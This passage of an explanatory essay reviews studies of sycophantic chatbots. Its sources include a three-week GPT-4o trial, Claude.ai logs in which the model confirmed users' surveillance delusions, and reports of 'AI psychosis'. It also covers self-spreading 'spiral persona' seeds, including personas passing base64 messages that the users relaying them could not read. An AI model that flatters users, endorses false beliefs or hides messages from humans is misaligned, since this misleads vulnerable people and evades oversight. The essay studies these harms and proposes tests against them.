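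Slanted autocomplete suggestions changed people's opinions in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, perhaps because the slant appeared in text they were writing as their own. People may be more guarded when someone openly argues against them.

### Three weeks with a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, because researchers can learn little about a habit from a single conversation. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o that either supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose personal topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

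People who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to turn to it for advice than the neutral group did, and their preference for close friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with them. The flattering chatbot may have led them to expect more of their friends than friends could easily give. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

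These effects are small, and the lower satisfaction comes from a measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had registered as exploratory. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect. People in the flattered group were no less willing to admit they might be wrong, felt no less understood by other people and did not rate themselves significantly more highly. They were also no more certain of their opinions than the neutral group. The trial shows a change in whom people want to ask next, but not the week-by-week hardening of views that a simple account of the loop would predict.

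In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. People who skip that conversation don't hear any objection the friend or relative might have, which could strengthen the loop by removing a check on it.

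The chatbot in the three-week trial kept no memory between conversations, yet people in both the sycophantic and neutral groups felt increasingly understood, so the change probably came from the users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis that had the opposite result. Over seven short conversations in three weeks, people came to like a chatbot less and told it less about themselves. Current models are much better to talk to, which may explain the difference.

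Other measures of harm are less consistent. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., Science, 2026) found that flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with a chatbot once and found that the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more. Both results can be true, because someone can be reluctant to apologize without blaming the other person more.

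A four-week trial of ChatGPT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also had mixed results. According to the summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialized slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. That last result is only a correlation, and lonely people may have had more reason to talk to the chatbot.

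### Signs of the loop in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, whereas in experiments, researchers pay people to talk about assigned topics. Claude models read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the main measure is "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as someone regretting a message that Claude had drafted for them:

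| What the conversation could distort | How it could happen | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a false belief or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but the rate for each was above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

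The conversations about beliefs look most like a loop. Typically, the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Some users went from a vague suspicion to an elaborate story of surveillance, with Claude replying "CONFIRMED" to everyday events such as a technical glitch. Most groups of such conversations escalated. Claude mostly endorsed what the user already believed and seldom invented facts. When people handed over moral judgments or actions, the pattern was usually stable, and users kept coming back for new verdicts or scripts.

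Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Low ratings would therefore be an unreliable warning sign of such conversations.

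Logs can't show what caused any of this. Someone already convinced that the neighbors are spying would produce an alarming transcript even if Claude responded carefully, and there is no version of the same conversation with different replies to compare it with. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a person over time. Among conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common over the year to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had recently come out, but the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide.

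The rates are approximate. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a person's. A moderate case marked as severe would count as agreement under that test, so a rate that includes only severe cases could still be wrong. The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

### Reports of delusions

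In the most serious reports, people developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, which the press often calls "AI psychosis". *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) proposes that a feedback loop, which it calls bidirectional belief amplification, could explain these cases. The loop can arise when someone who is isolated or inclined to see confirmation everywhere talks with a chatbot that agrees readily and adapts to its user. Each strengthens the other's statements, the person withdraws from people who might disagree, and the belief becomes harder to question. The paper uses "believes" of a chatbot only to mean that it can play the part of someone who holds the belief.

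This is a hypothesis, which they supported with a simulation. It fits the escalating conversations in the Claude logs, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot causes an illness, worsens one or is incidental to it. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the reported cases involve people with existing mental health conditions. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) adds that nobody knows the diagnosis in most of them. It also objects to the name, because in a classic folie à deux a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who isn't psychotic, and a chatbot doesn't have psychosis.

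Press reports suggest that other people can see the problem. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, moderators of a pro-AI forum described banning people who thought they had made an incredible discovery or created a god. But moderators can't tell from posts what state of mind these people were in before they started using a chatbot.

### Prompts that travel through people

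Sometimes the user passes the model's words on to other models. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes people who publish text on behalf of a chatbot persona that claims to have "awakened". Lopez calls these "spiral personas" because they write constantly about spirals. The text can spread as follows:

1. A chatbot, usually GPT-4o, takes on such a persona, and its user becomes attached to it.
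2. The chatbot and user produce a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in another model.
3. The user posts the seed online.
4. Someone else pastes it into a chatbot. If the persona appears and that person also starts posting, the cycle repeats.

Some users also save a "spore", a longer description that lets a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others post manifestos meant to end up in the training data of future models. In one case, two personas exchanged messages in base64, an encoding that people can't read without a decoder, so the users copying the messages back and forth probably didn't know what they contained.

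A seed is a prompt that a model writes and a person passes on. It can work because models continue in the style of their context. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even in GPT-5. No model has to intend this. If some seeds encourage people to share them, those seeds will spread further, as chain letters do.

Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reported having recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The search covered only people who post, many of them in forums about AI sentience, so it would have missed anyone who tried a seed, found it silly and stopped. Lopez listed heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison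 group, so the list might simply describe who joins such forums.

Prior or developing illness may explain some cases. One commenter described about three months of grandiose delusions, little appetite and feeling high, and thought it was a new kind of trance. Another replied that these were textbook signs of mania and urged the first to see a psychologist. The first commenter had also been short of sleep because of work, so the chatbot's effect can't be separated from other causes even in this detailed account.

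Another possibility is that some users are role-playing. People who paste in a prompt that promises to awaken an AI are asking for a performance, and one commenter compared the model to a curved mirror that enlarges the user's own ideas. Others may sincerely believe that a conscious being needs help and post its messages out of misguided kindness. Lopez accepted that many users act out of altruism or curiosity but thought the chatbots also fed their sense of importance.

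The timing suggests that the model itself mattered. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on March 27. Illness and role-play alone wouldn't explain the increase, but shared seeds might, since one successful prompt can quickly produce many similar personas.

Lopez thinks the personas mostly arose without a plan, and calls them "parasitic" only when the user is harmed. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict. Checking those predictions would test the idea better than seeing how well it describes cases already found. Complete chat histories would also help by showing whether the user or the model first brought up the awakening.

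### Noticing and weakening the loop

The sales manager who blames a new supplier could write down that view, and how confident they are in it, before opening the chatbot. Comparing the note with their opinion a few weeks later would show whether the view had changed. Writing it down may not prevent a change, because people in the face experiment committed to an answer in every round before seeing the AI's, and their answers still became more biased. No experiment here tested whether keeping and comparing such a note helps people correct themselves.

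Another precaution is to ask again in a fresh session, with saved memory turned off and the question worded neutrally. "Why did the new supplier hurt our sales?" assumes the answer. The manager could write:

> Here are last year's monthly sales and a dated list of changes in the business. What could explain the fall? For each explanation, list what in the figures supports it and what counts against it.

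There is good reason to expect a new session to help, because Jiang and colleagues found that the chatbot's position moved during the conversation, and a new session removes that history. But the three-week trial suggests that it can't undo changes in the manager's own views, which may now affect which sales figures the manager includes. Asking the same question as someone who thinks the supplier did well would show how much the answer depends on who seems to be asking. This advice is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy.

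Outside evidence has somewhat more support. In the simple model of the loop, checking the figures was enough to reverse the drift, and in the experiment with moving dots, accurate information improved people's own judgments. Lopez also reports that users of spiral personas most often broke away after a lie too obvious to ignore. The evidence has to come from somewhere the chatbot doesn't control, such as the delivery records or a colleague who dealt with the supplier. A summary of the records by the same chatbot could repeat the slant. Since flattery seems to make people feel they have talked enough, the manager should arrange to speak to the colleague before starting the chat.

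General warnings seem less effective, since they made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. Glickman and Sharot suggest that greater awareness might help with the kind of bias they studied, but they didn't test this.

Offering users a choice of chatbot style doesn't solve the problem either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

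Developers can edit a chatbot's replies before users see them. To make their neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove praise and agreement from each draft. People who used it kept a stronger preference for advice from friends and family than those who used the sycophantic version. But the sycophantic version was instructed to flatter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same editing would improve an ordinary chatbot.

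Developers should also test for the loop over many turns, because the first reply may look fine. One way would be to have two simulated users discuss the same question with the model for 20 turns. Both supply the same facts, but one believes that the supplier caused the fall in sales and the other doubts it. After every few turns, the developer copies each conversation and asks the model how likely it is that the supplier was to blame:

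divergence = estimate after talking to the believer − estimate after talking to the doubter

If both conversations contain the same evidence, the divergence should stay close to zero. If it grows with each turn, the model is following the users' opinions. For example, if the model answers 80% to the believer and 30% to the doubter, the 50-point difference comes from the users' opinions alone.

This would test only the model's half of the loop. *The Psychogenic Machine* uses simulated conversations to test whether models reinforce delusions, which is safer than exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that might make them worse. But developers would have to follow real users for weeks, and measure their beliefs outside the chatbot, to learn whether a lower divergence protects anyone.
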